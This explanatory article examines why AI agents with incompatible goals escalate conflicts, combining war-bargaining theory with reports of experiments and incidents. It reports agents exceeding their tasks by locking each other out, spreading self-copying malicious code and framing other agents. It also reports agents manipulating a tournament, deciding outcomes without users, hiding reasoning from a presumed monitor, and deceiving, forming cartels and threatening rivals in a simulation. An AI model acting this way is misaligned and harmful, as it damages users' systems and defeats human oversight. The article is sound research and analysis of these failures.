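# Escalation of conflicts between AI agents over goals other than resources

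## What is a conflict over something other than resources, and why is fighting a puzzle?

Artificial intelligence (AI) agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. As companies deploy more of them in the same codebases, markets and websites, agents with different goals meet, and sometimes those goals cannot all be achieved. Often the reason is scarcity, as when two agents need the same processor in the same hour. A non-resource dispute is a conflict in which the parties want incompatible states of the world, and a larger supply of goods would not remove the incompatibility.

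In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a conflict over something other than resources. In its turf war experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and they began sabotaging one another.

Researchers who study groups of AI agents tend to think of conflict in terms of scarcity. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), for example, traces conflicts of interest to clashes over limited resources and to goals that contradict a platform's rules. The theory of why anyone fights at all comes from political scientists who study war. Their standard example of something to fight over is territory, though states have also gone to war over who should be king. Their arguments depend on what the parties want and what they lose by fighting, so the arguments also apply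 to software, at least when it acts rationally.

### Agents and their goals

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls AI systems agentic when they can operate independently in pursuit of a goal. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets stricter conditions. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, work toward objectives by planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment across interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first condition. All three conditions matter for conflict. For example, a program has to change something to get in another's way, and it needs memory to detect that somebody has undone its work.

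Older software had some of these properties too, but according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), combining them in a single general-purpose system is new. Such a system usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues call its principal in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Two agents can be at odds even if their principals have never heard of each other.

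"Goal" is harder to define. The usual workaround is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether that helps predict what it does. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight, after which even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because saying that a system has a goal only reports how well a formal model fits it.

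The objection is only a limited problem for most purposes in the study of disputes. If an agent undoes every change that moves a program away from the language Rust, "it wants the program in Rust" predicts its next move well enough, whatever goes on inside it. The objection is a bigger problem when somebody has to tell what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, because the same behaviour may fit both descriptions. Written instructions help but do not settle every case. In July 2026 hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety* they took that goal from another AI agent, not from any human.

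### Would more goods end it?

That question is the test for a non-resource dispute. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and they flooded it. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. This was a resource dispute, because enough bandwidth for every agent would have ended it. More servers, memory or time would not have ended the dispute between the three agents in the turf war experiment, because their instructions called for one program to end up in three different languages.

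For this test, "goods" has to include copies of the thing in dispute. If each principal would have been content with a private copy of the program in the language of its choice, two extra servers would have settled the quarrel, and it would have been about resources. Copies don't help if each wants the version that the customers use to run in its own language. Similarly, Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, uses a holy site as an example of something two countries cannot split. A second site might satisfy a country that wants somewhere to worship, but not one that wants that particular hill. Whether a conflict is over resources therefore depends on what the parties want, and an observer who sees only what they are fighting over can get it wrong.

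Some failures that look like disputes over a rule are failures to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had a stake in which side they used. Both were supposed to let the ambulance through, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it. For this to be a dispute, a driver would have to insist on pulling left even after learning that everyone else pulled right.

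### What the parties may want

The simplest disputes over something other than resources arise when agents' goals require one shared object to be in incompatible states. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers use bots, small rule-based programs, to maintain articles. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) found that between 2001 and 2010 these bots often undid each other's edits, in some cases for years. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) attributes this mainly to differing guidelines and instructions, which meant that text that followed one bot's rules broke another's.

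Such fights were rarer than the first count suggested. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), a replication, sorted the same kind of reverts by type. In English Wikipedia articles, 45 per cent fixed redirects that pointed to other redirects, and 49 per cent maintained links between language editions. The researchers could identify only 1.39 per cent as bot fights, though they said they had probably missed some.

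An agent may also have preferences about how others act, even when those actions don't affect anything of its own. Abortion is the obvious example in human politics. In a hypothetical example with AI agents, one is told to ensure that no agent on a platform contacts customers without their consent, and another is told to contact as many customers as possible. A longer list of customers would give the first agent more to object to, because the second would have more customers to contact.

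Disputes over relative standing arise when each party wants to rank above the other. Giving both more goods does not change which one ranks higher. Clifton suggests that AI agents might come to care about rank if developers select those that score best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then benefit by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly worries about training in which several agents share a task and each is rewarded for its apparent contribution. That would give them reason to claim credit deceptively, or to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Both are predictions about training, and neither author reports an agent that has learned to value rank for its own sake.

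The remaining kind of conflict is over retribution or fairness. One party wants another to suffer for something it did, or rejects a settlement that would leave it better off because it considers the terms unfair. For example, two agents might have to divide the proceeds of joint work, when one believes equal shares are fair and the other believes shares should depend on contribution. Doubling the proceeds would not reconcile these rules, so if each agent cares about its rule for its own sake, the conflict is over something other than resources, even though they are dividing money.

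### How goal disputes turn into resource disputes

An agent needs some means to pursue any goal. For example, an agent that wants a program to stay in Rust needs an account on the machine, permission to change files and some processor time, and a rival can stop it by taking any of these away. The agents in the turf war experiment disabled each other's accounts, though nobody had told them to care about accounts.

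Anderson gives a general reason to expect this. Ambitious goals require more computing power and more privileges than a lone agent usually has, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to win over other agents or force them to help. He drew the argument from the attack on Hugging Face but concedes that the incident gives it mixed support. The agents there seem to have looked for each other mostly after getting stuck, which fits the argument, but the group then kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its own cybersecurity tests.

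Increasing the supply of what agents need to pursue their goals helps more in some conflicts than in others. Extra processor time would end a contest over processor time, although two agents with incompatible goals might then undo each other's work faster. Giving every agent full administrative access to a machine (root access) would not end a contest over control, because each could still revoke the others' access. An agent may therefore fight for exclusive control even when it does not value control for its own sake, and from outside it will look like an agent that wants power.

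So the test has to apply to what the parties ultimately want. If they would still want incompatible things after each had every means it could ask for, short of the power to overrule the others, they have a dispute over goals, with a dispute over resources added to it. Most real cases are probably mixtures of this sort. In such cases, findings about contests over money or territory should apply fairly well to the struggle for access and control, but they are a weaker guide to whether the parties will ever give up the goal that started it.

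### Escalation, bounded disputes and severe disputes

A conflict escalates when each side responds to the other with more harmful or less reversible actions. Repeating the same action is not escalation. For example, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports that pairs of Wikipedia bots reverted each other for years without any human editor noticing. Each bot kept making the same small edit, which the other then undid, and neither bot's rules provided for anything worse.

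That was a bounded dispute, one whose harm levels off or ends while it is still small and mostly reversible. In a severe dispute, the harm is large, hard to reverse, or falls on many parties outside the dispute. How long a dispute lasts is a poor guide to its severity, as the bots show, and so is the importance of its subject. A disagreement about programming languages can remain a series of competing edits or take down a service that thousands of people rely on, depending on what the agents are able to do and how they respond to each other.

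### The puzzle of costly conflict

Escalation is hard to explain because it usually hurts both sides. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states keep fighting wars even though wars are costly. He argued that an explanation must show what stops the two sides from settling, not just that each expected to gain more than it lost. Both sides know in advance that a fight will destroy something, so they could agree on roughly the outcome they expect the fight to produce, skip the fight, and share what they save.

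A small example shows the logic. Agents A and B contest a prize that is worth 1 to whichever gets all of it. Each wins a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting costs each of them 0.1, win or lose. The value of fighting, for either agent, is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Together the agents expect 0.8 from fighting over a prize worth 1, because fighting loses them the other 0.2. Suppose they settle instead, with a share *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. A does better than by fighting if *x* is above 0.4, and B does better if 1 − *x* is above 0.4, which means that *x* is below 0.6. Both agents therefore prefer any split between 0.4 and 0.6 to a fight, and at either limit one agent is indifferent. The set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting is the bargaining range, which here is 0.2 wide.

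The prize can be something other than money. Fearon represents the issue as a line from 0, B's favourite outcome, to 1, A's favourite. A position *x* on the line could be, for example, the share of a program's modules that use A's preferred language. If A would win a fight with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting to the two sides are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer any settlement between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs.

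| Case | A's chance of winning | Cost to each | A's value of fighting | B's value of fighting | Bargaining range (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A is stronger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Even match, issue matters ten times as much | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

If A is stronger, the bargaining range shifts in A's favour but stays the same width. The last row matters more for non-resource disputes. Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the stakes, so the same damage counts for less when the parties care more about the issue. An agent that has a single instruction and cares about little else may give almost no weight to the damage done in pursuing it. Anthropic notes that agents sometimes take a directive literally and pursue it at the expense of broader objectives. Two such agents would still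 have a bargaining range, but it could be so narrow that a small error of judgement on either side would make them miss it.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Second, the parties are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning they like a certain half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the issue allows intermediate settlements. Fearon thought none of these assumptions particularly demanding for states. For AI agents with incompatible instructions, the third is the most doubtful, since an agent told to move a whole program into Rust may get no credit for moving half of it.

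A costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other available outcome. Clifton applies this definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of broadly human ability or beyond, but acknowledges that it does not single out the conflicts that are especially bad. The definition considers only how the parties fare, while a conflict's severity also depends on how it affects everyone else. Two agents that waste an hour of computing time on a pointless quarrel are in a costly conflict, but a fight that wrecks a hospital's records might not be one if the agents themselves lose nothing by it.

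### Why rational agents may still fight

Fearon considered private information and the inability to commit convincing answers to his puzzle. He thought a third answer, indivisibility, was logically sound but less persuasive. Clifton adapts the list to AGI and adds miscoordination and preferences under which conflict does not leave the agents worse off. "Rational" here means only that an agent maximises its expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

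- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. If both agents in the example put their chance of winning at 0.9, each expects 0.8 from a fight, and no division of the prize can give both of them that much.
- Inability to commit: a settlement exists that both prefer to fighting, but one side would later gain by breaking it. The other side foresees this and refuses.
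- Indivisibility: the issue may have only two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, neither of which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon answers that the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, and Powell (2006) likewise denies that indivisibility empties the bargaining range.
- Miscoordination: several peaceful settlements are available, and each agent holds out for a different one because it expects the other to give way. (Hammond and colleagues keep the word for agents that share a goal, like the two drivers.)
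- Preferences under which conflict is not costly: a purely spiteful agent counts the other's losses as gains, and an unforgiving one would rather punish for ever than accept any settlement but its own. Clifton thinks the extreme forms unlikely, but milder conflict-prone preferences narrow the bargaining range and make the other causes more dangerous.

Clifton believes this list covers every way expected-utility maximisers can end up in a costly conflict, apart from a few implausible edge cases. Even if that is true, the list only gives conditions that make a fight possible and doesn't predict when one will happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

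Fearon also set aside explanations based on the biases and mistakes that lead people to neglect the losses from war, because he wanted to know whether rational states could fight. There is less reason to assume that the AI agents now in use calculate well. An agent that has misread the situation, or has not considered that the other agent might also be under orders, can miss an available settlement.

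## What happens when AI agents are given incompatible goals?

In Anthropic's turf war experiment, none of the three agents knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other for saboteurs and responded with sabotage. How the conflict ended varied more by model. Agents running on some models usually reached a truce, while those running on others tended to keep sabotaging each other until one had locked the rest out or time ran out.

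### Three migrations of one program

Anthropic tested several of its Claude language models, including Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, the newer Opus 4.8, and two models from its most capable class, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The three agents in each run were copies of the same model.

Each copy worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A fourth virtual machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server out of users' sight. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the backend was in Python, and the agents' target languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. Each model had 120 four-hour runs.

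None of the three jobs was malicious. Companies often move programs to new languages, and an agent working alone on the machine could have proceeded with its job. But any agent that succeeded undid the work of the other two. The agents also had enough control over the fourth machine to shut each other out. One Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that it had root access.

Anthropic wanted to know whether agents would recognise that they ought to stop. People leave a lot out of their instructions. A sensible assistant asked to buy new shoes knows that the person also cares about the size and price. Likewise, a company that orders a migration presumably does not want it to destroy another team's work. An agent that discovers a second migration in progress therefore has a good reason to stop and ask which one the company wants.

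### From interference to sabotage

An agent that does not know about the others can learn of them only through what they do. It installs its version of the backend and later finds a different program running in its place. This could mean that somebody else has a conflicting job, or that somebody is trying to stop it. Agents built on every model that Anthropic tested quickly concluded that somebody was trying to stop them.

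The agents were partly right, since the others did mean to replace their work, but only because they had orders to install their own versions. An agent needs to message a colleague whose job conflicts with its own, but it has to keep a saboteur out. If an agent starts defending its version, for example by reinstalling it whenever it disappears, it looks like a saboteur to the other two, and many conflicts begin to escalate this way.

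The agents protected their own work and attacked the others' at the same time. Anthropic describes several kinds of sabotage:

- Lockouts, in which an agent disabled the others' accounts or removed their rights on the machine.
- Automated attacks, in which an agent wrote a program that kept finding and shutting down whatever its rivals were running.
- Disguise, in which an agent made its own programs look harmless, or installed malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent.

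The attacks became more aggressive as the runs went on, and some of the malicious code could copy itself.

Some of these kinds of sabotage probably make a settlement harder to reach than others. A lockout is visible, and the agent responsible can usually reverse it. An automated attack continues after the agent that launched it has changed its mind, so someone has to find and remove the program before the conflict can end. Disguise may be the worst, because the victim blames the wrong agent. With three parties, two can end up fighting over something the third did, and neither can settle the matter by talking to the other.

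The agents' written reasoning suggests they chose these tactics deliberately. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass its Rust program off as the TypeScript agent's work and called this "camouflage". A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other two agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable for everyone.

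The second agent did take the damage from fighting into account. In Fearon's account, such damage makes a settlement attractive. This agent treated it as a reason to win quickly, because it was comparing a lockout with endless fighting and was not considering a settlement.

### Force, passivity, truce or no settlement

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | What it required | What it meant for the three tasks |
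|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | The winner could finish and the others could not |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part | The remaining agent could finish unopposed |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | All stopped, or they agreed on one language |
| Not settled | None of these happened | The fight outlasted the run |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest truce rate, with 98 per cent of its 120 runs ending in a truce. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would run from about 93 to 99 per cent, so the sample size is not a serious concern. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all, and dozens of their conflicts stayed unresolved. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

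Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They then had to tell each other, which they did through text files or the notes that programmers attach to code changes. In many of these runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a program it had hidden in the background, and added that its peers had behaved with integrity.

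In passive runs, agents gave up because they were unwilling to escalate further. This limits the damage, but it also lets the agent least willing to stop get its way. If agents that back down became common, persistence would be an advantage, and a user whose agent had backed down might be tempted to tell the next one to hold out longer.

### What the final outcome leaves out

The 98 per cent figure describes how the Mythos 5 runs ended and gives little information about what happened earlier. Models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed what it had done, and the three agents agreed a truce. Anthropic shows the earlier use of force in its chart of how long each run took to settle, but counts such runs as truces in its final outcomes.

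On a system that people depend on, the time between the lockout and the truce could matter most. Customers might lose a service for an hour, or an agent might delete something that nobody can recover. Whether the dispute stayed bounded would depend on that damage, even if the agents were polite at the end. An agreement that follows a lockout may also be less voluntary than it looks, because an agent that has just shown it can exclude the others has a strong bargaining position even after restoring their access.

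Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its ability to get along with other agents. A more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative, and it can use force sooner. Someone who looked only at final outcomes could easily conclude that greater capability makes models more restrained.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the application's performance in each language and give the backend to the winner. In one of these, the Rust agent expected its language to win and looked for measures that would favour Rust but appear neutral to the others. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself against being seen looking for a measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

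A tournament makes sense as a way to end a fight over something that cannot be split, and it resembles the drawing of lots that Fearon suggested. Suppose each agent values its own language at 1 and either of the others at 0, has a one in three chance of winning a fight, and loses *c* by fighting. Fighting is then worth 1/3 − *c* to each agent. A fair tournament with no such loss is worth 1/3, which is better for every agent.

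If Rust instead has an 80 per cent chance of winning the tournament and the other two have 10 per cent each, the Go and TypeScript agents should accept only if 1/3 − *c* is less than 0.1, so *c* must be more than about 0.23. The harm from fighting would have to be nearly a quarter of the value of winning. Perhaps the losing agents did expect that much harm. Or they may have failed to see that the contest favoured Rust, or cared about something besides their own language, such as keeping the backend working. The last possibility would be encouraging, because agents that care about several things have more to bargain with.

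The tournament stopped the sabotage, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for under a deal they knew nothing about. Anthropic presents this as a drawback of autonomy, which it says reduces human oversight and corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction. The truce category includes both agents that stopped and called for a human and agents that decided the matter themselves. These outcomes are equally peaceful, but a company that needed its backend in Go would have good reason to prefer agents that call for a human.

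### Why some models made peace

Anthropic suspects that two things help agents coordinate. The first is what it calls thoughtfulness, which means consistently considering what other agents believe and want, and predicting their reactions before acting. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. The second is how an agent uses its autonomy. Persistence helps an agent finish a task, but it can also prolong a conflict. Developers want agents to overcome obstacles without help, but also to recognise when an obstacle is another person's legitimate work and stop.

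Some of the company's other tests fit the first explanation. In one, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game together, with a shared forum and no conflicting goals. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 sets of code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game. The proposals often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. The two models that did worst in the turf war therefore also coordinated poorly when the agents shared a goal. At least part of their trouble in the turf war may have been a general weakness at working around other agents, which opposed goals made worse.

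Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the game, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. They couldn't work separately in the turf war because there was only one backend. They still settled it, which suggests that they can resolve conflicts as well as avoid them, at least after they have fought.

In another test, each agent in a group of four had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could choose correctly only if its members shared those facts and took them seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the best option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. An agent has to realise that the others do not know what it knows, and a similar ability seems to be needed in the turf war. But groups also do better on this test when their members trust a lone dissenter, so the results do not measure that ability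 alone.

Training is an alternative explanation. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, the company attributed this to training Claude for business tasks and training it to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared once the company removed that training from Opus 4.8.

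According to a February 2026 company report quoted by sola-fide-web.pages.dev (2026), Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models, including those of other developers, to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. NDTV quoted the same report as describing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", the digital keys that give access to a system, during internal use. An agent with these habits would probably handle a conflict with other agents badly even if it understood them well.

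The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the models differ in both capability and training. A better test would use one model and vary only its training, or only whether it is reminded that other agents may have orders too. The reminder might make a real difference, because Anthropic found that all its models understand in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting.

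### An accidental turf war

The idea for the experiment came from something Anthropic had seen in real deployment, but the company does not identify the case. A likely candidate is the "multiagent turf wars" that Anthropic detected while monitoring internal traffic. They are mentioned in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of these models published two months earlier. Neither document connects them to the experiment, so the link is only a plausible guess.

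In the case that the monitoring found, Mythos 5 agents were supposed to solve mathematical problems. A fault in the software that launched them caused some to start in the same working directory, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised their processes, launched decoys and wrote background programs to remove duplicates.

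The agents also misunderstood why their processes kept dying. Other agents were responsible, but some concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and reacting to certain words. They began to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary", trying to hide their reasoning from a monitor that had nothing to do with their problem. This mistake made things worse, as did the one in the later experiment, where agents mistook the effects of conflicting orders for malice.

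This dispute was over resources. The agents had no reason to care what happened to each other's mathematics, and giving them separate directories and request limits would have ended it. Yet they used much the same tactics as the agents in the turf war experiment. This suggests that agents can start sabotaging each other without having incompatible goals, and it may be enough that something they do not understand interrupts their work.

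When agents have incompatible goals, the interference continues even after they understand each other. Two mathematics agents that recognised the mix-up could both finish their work if somebody separated them. But three agents ordered to use three different languages would still have to decide whose language to use, even if they understood each other completely.

Anderson expects accidents of this kind to become easier to cause. He argues that if training makes agents more eager to complete their tasks, subtler mistakes could set off surprising conflicts, even between agents meant to cooperate. The mathematics case fits that description well, since nobody intended the agents to compete.

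The monitoring also gives a rough idea of how rare such fights were inside one company. Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic, and this was the only instance it observed. It was rarer than the attempts to get around restrictions that the same monitoring found in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. These figures are hard to compare with the results of the experiment, because they measure different things:

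how often turf wars occur = how often agents with clashing tasks share a system × how often they fight when they do.

The monitoring is evidence about the left-hand side, for one company in one period. The experiment is evidence only about the last term, because its setup guaranteed that the agents would clash. The overall rate could be low just because agents seldom met, in which case it would rise as companies deployed more agents in the same places.

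### How far the results carry

The agents were following instructions unrelated to any values of their own. Claude presumably has no lasting preference for Rust, so once an agent understood that the instructions conflicted, it had little reason besides obedience to continue, and it could reasonably guess that its user would prefer a working backend to a continuing conflict. A party that rejects the others' aims on principle would not change its mind on learning that those aims were sincere. The high rate of truces may therefore overstate how easily agents would settle a dispute over values. But the sabotage is more worrying because the dispute was so trivial.

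Using three copies of one model probably affected the results too. Anthropic found that copies behave much more alike than people do. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody betrays anyone, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

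Similarity between agents could escalate or calm a turf war. Three copies of a suspicious model may all escalate at once, while three copies of a conciliatory one are likely to make similar proposals and find the same terms fair, which may help explain Mythos 5's record. If one Sonnet 4.6 agent shared the backend with two Mythos 5 agents, the truce might fail because it requires every agent's consent. Mixed groups like this are likely on a system used by several companies, and the results for identical copies are a weak guide to how such groups would behave.

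Unlike an ordinary workplace, the setting had no arbiter and no forum of the kind Anthropic provided in its other experiments, so the agents had to find each other and invent a way to talk. An arbiter or a forum might have prevented many of the fights. The truces are more impressive because some agents reached them without this help.

The agents also had more power than most jobs require. Kevin Surace, the head of the security company Token, told TechRadar that the danger came from combining intelligence and autonomy with excessive privilege, and recommended that no agent should be able to disable another's identity. This is a vendor's view, but it fits the experiment, in which agents that won by force usually did so by locking out their rivals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, also warns that greater autonomy and access can turn small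 conceptual mistakes into irreversible actions on a system. Without such access, the three agents would still have disagreed about the language but would have had fewer ways to hurt each other.

It is also unclear whether the agents behaved as they would outside a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many of its other recent models to consider that it may be in a test. The artificial setup of three conflicting migrations could easily make an agent suspect this, and an agent that expects someone to read its messages has a reason to apologise. When the company tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested in other evaluations, its behaviour did not change dramatically, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

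The best result also came from a model that most people cannot use. At its release in June 2026, Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the two have the same underlying weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that, in ordinary use, route cybersecurity requests to an Opus model. If three Fable 5 agents began to attack each other's programs, the safeguards might stop the attack or pass the dispute to a different model halfway through.

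All of these were Claude models, so the results do not show how other developers' agents would behave, or how they would behave towards Claude. Anderson points out that developers' system cards contain hardly any multi-agent evaluations, and names Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 as the exceptions. The June card also has multi-agent tests of web search and programming, but these measure what agents can accomplish together, which is little evidence of what they do when their orders conflict.

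There was also no comparison with people. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told TechRadar that a human developer in the same position would message a colleague and that resolving the matter would take days. The agents, he said, "skipped every social brake". That seems right for most offices, where people know who their colleagues are and expect to see them again. It is less obvious for three strangers with administrative access to one machine, no way to contact each other and four hours to finish.

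Krell also said that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. Anthropic's account does not include this claim, and it describes many truces in which agents admitted what they had done and asked for a human. His more useful observation is that an attacker could start a fight without taking control of any agent, by altering the shared system so that one agent's work appeared to be under attack by another. If he is right, companies giving conflicting orders by mistake will not be the only cause of turf wars, because somebody who gains from the disruption could start them on purpose.

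## Are disputes over values and principles harder to settle than disputes over resources?

A party that holds a principle for its own sake gives up something it cares about if it stops fighting, unlike the agents in the turf war experiment. It may also be fighting over something that can't be divided, want its opponent to suffer, or refuse on principle terms that would leave it better off. But parties that want different things can sometimes both get them, which is rarely true of two parties that want the same money.

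### When nobody can split the prize

In the basic example, both agents prefer any split between 0.4 and 0.6 to a fight. If the prize is indivisible, meaning that splitting it would destroy its value to them, one agent must get 1 and the other 0, and the agent that gets 0 would rather fight for an expected 0.4.

The agents could toss a fair coin. Before the toss, each expects 0.5 from it, which is more than the 0.4 it expects from a fight. Afterwards the loser has 0 and still expects 0.4 from a fight, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site.

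Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Any fight gives each side some probability of winning the prize and destroys something in the process. A lottery with the same probabilities destroys nothing, so both sides must prefer it, even if they enjoy gambling, because it is just as much of a gamble. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both firms choose arbitration because it gives them about the same chances as a court at a lower cost. Arbitration would have little to offer if the losing firm could still go to court. In his view, the only obstacle to a deal is that the parties cannot bind themselves to it.

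Indivisibility makes agreements more fragile, even though Powell is right that a deal better than fighting exists. If the agents split a divisible prize evenly, each holds 0.5, which is more than it could expect from fighting, and neither has a reason to break the deal while their strength stays the same. If they toss a coin for an indivisible prize, the loser always has a reason to break the deal.

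His argument also assumes that the parties care only about who ends up with the prize. Many believers would find it degrading to toss a coin for a temple. Suppose this distaste lowers the value of the toss to each agent by *t*, to 0.5 − *t*. Each agent then prefers the toss to fighting only if *t* is less than 0.1, the harm a fight does to each of them. If a fight does little harm, even a mild distaste for the toss is enough to rule it out.

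Truly indivisible issues may be rare. *Dividing the Indivisible*, a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, notes that people usually call something indivisible when dividing it is difficult or costly rather than impossible. For example, a program written half in Rust and half in Go is awkward to maintain, but it can run. If the awkwardness lowers each agent's payoff by 0.05, an even split is still worth 0.45 to each, and they should take it. Splitting is worse than fighting only when it wastes more than the fight would.

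### Spite and unforgivingness

Some preferences shrink the bargaining range even when the prize divides perfectly well. Suppose that each agent is spiteful and subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. At *s* = 0 it is indifferent to how the other does, and at *s* = 1 it cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains. If A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest, A values the settlement at

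*x* − *s*(1 − *x*).

A fight gives each agent an expected 0.4, which A values at 0.4 − 0.4*s*. A therefore prefers to settle if

*x* > (0.4 + 0.6*s*) / (1 + *s*).

B's condition is the same, with 1 − *x* in place of *x*. The width of the bargaining range is then

(0.2 − 0.2*s*) / (1 + *s*).

| Spite of both agents (*s*) | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
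| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At *s* = 1, each agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. A fight that hurts both equally leaves this difference unchanged, so neither agent gains by avoiding it. If more destructive weapons meant that a fight lowered each agent's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range would be three times as wide for agents with little spite, but it would still be empty at *s* = 1.

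The range closes only if both agents are spiteful. If only A is, the width of the range is 0.2/(1 + *s*), which gets smaller as *s* grows but never reaches zero, so an ordinary agent can always find a deal with a spiteful one. At *s* = 1 the range runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and the ordinary agent has to offer at least 0.5, where 0.4 would have been enough without the spite. Spite can therefore benefit an agent, and so can a reputation for it, as long as most other agents are not spiteful.

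An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other than accept less than the share it considers its due. If two such agents each think they are due 0.55, they can't settle, because their demands add up to 1.1. Yet each demand lies inside the original range, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have accepted either one. Clifton notes that two unforgiving agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to.

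Two agents can disagree about whether to split a reward equally or according to contribution. If the agent that favours splitting by contribution did 70 per cent of the work, it demands 70 per cent of the reward, while its partner demands half. If they had done equal amounts of work, both rules would have recommended the same split, and the agents might never have noticed that they disagreed.

### What happens when people are offered money for a sacred value

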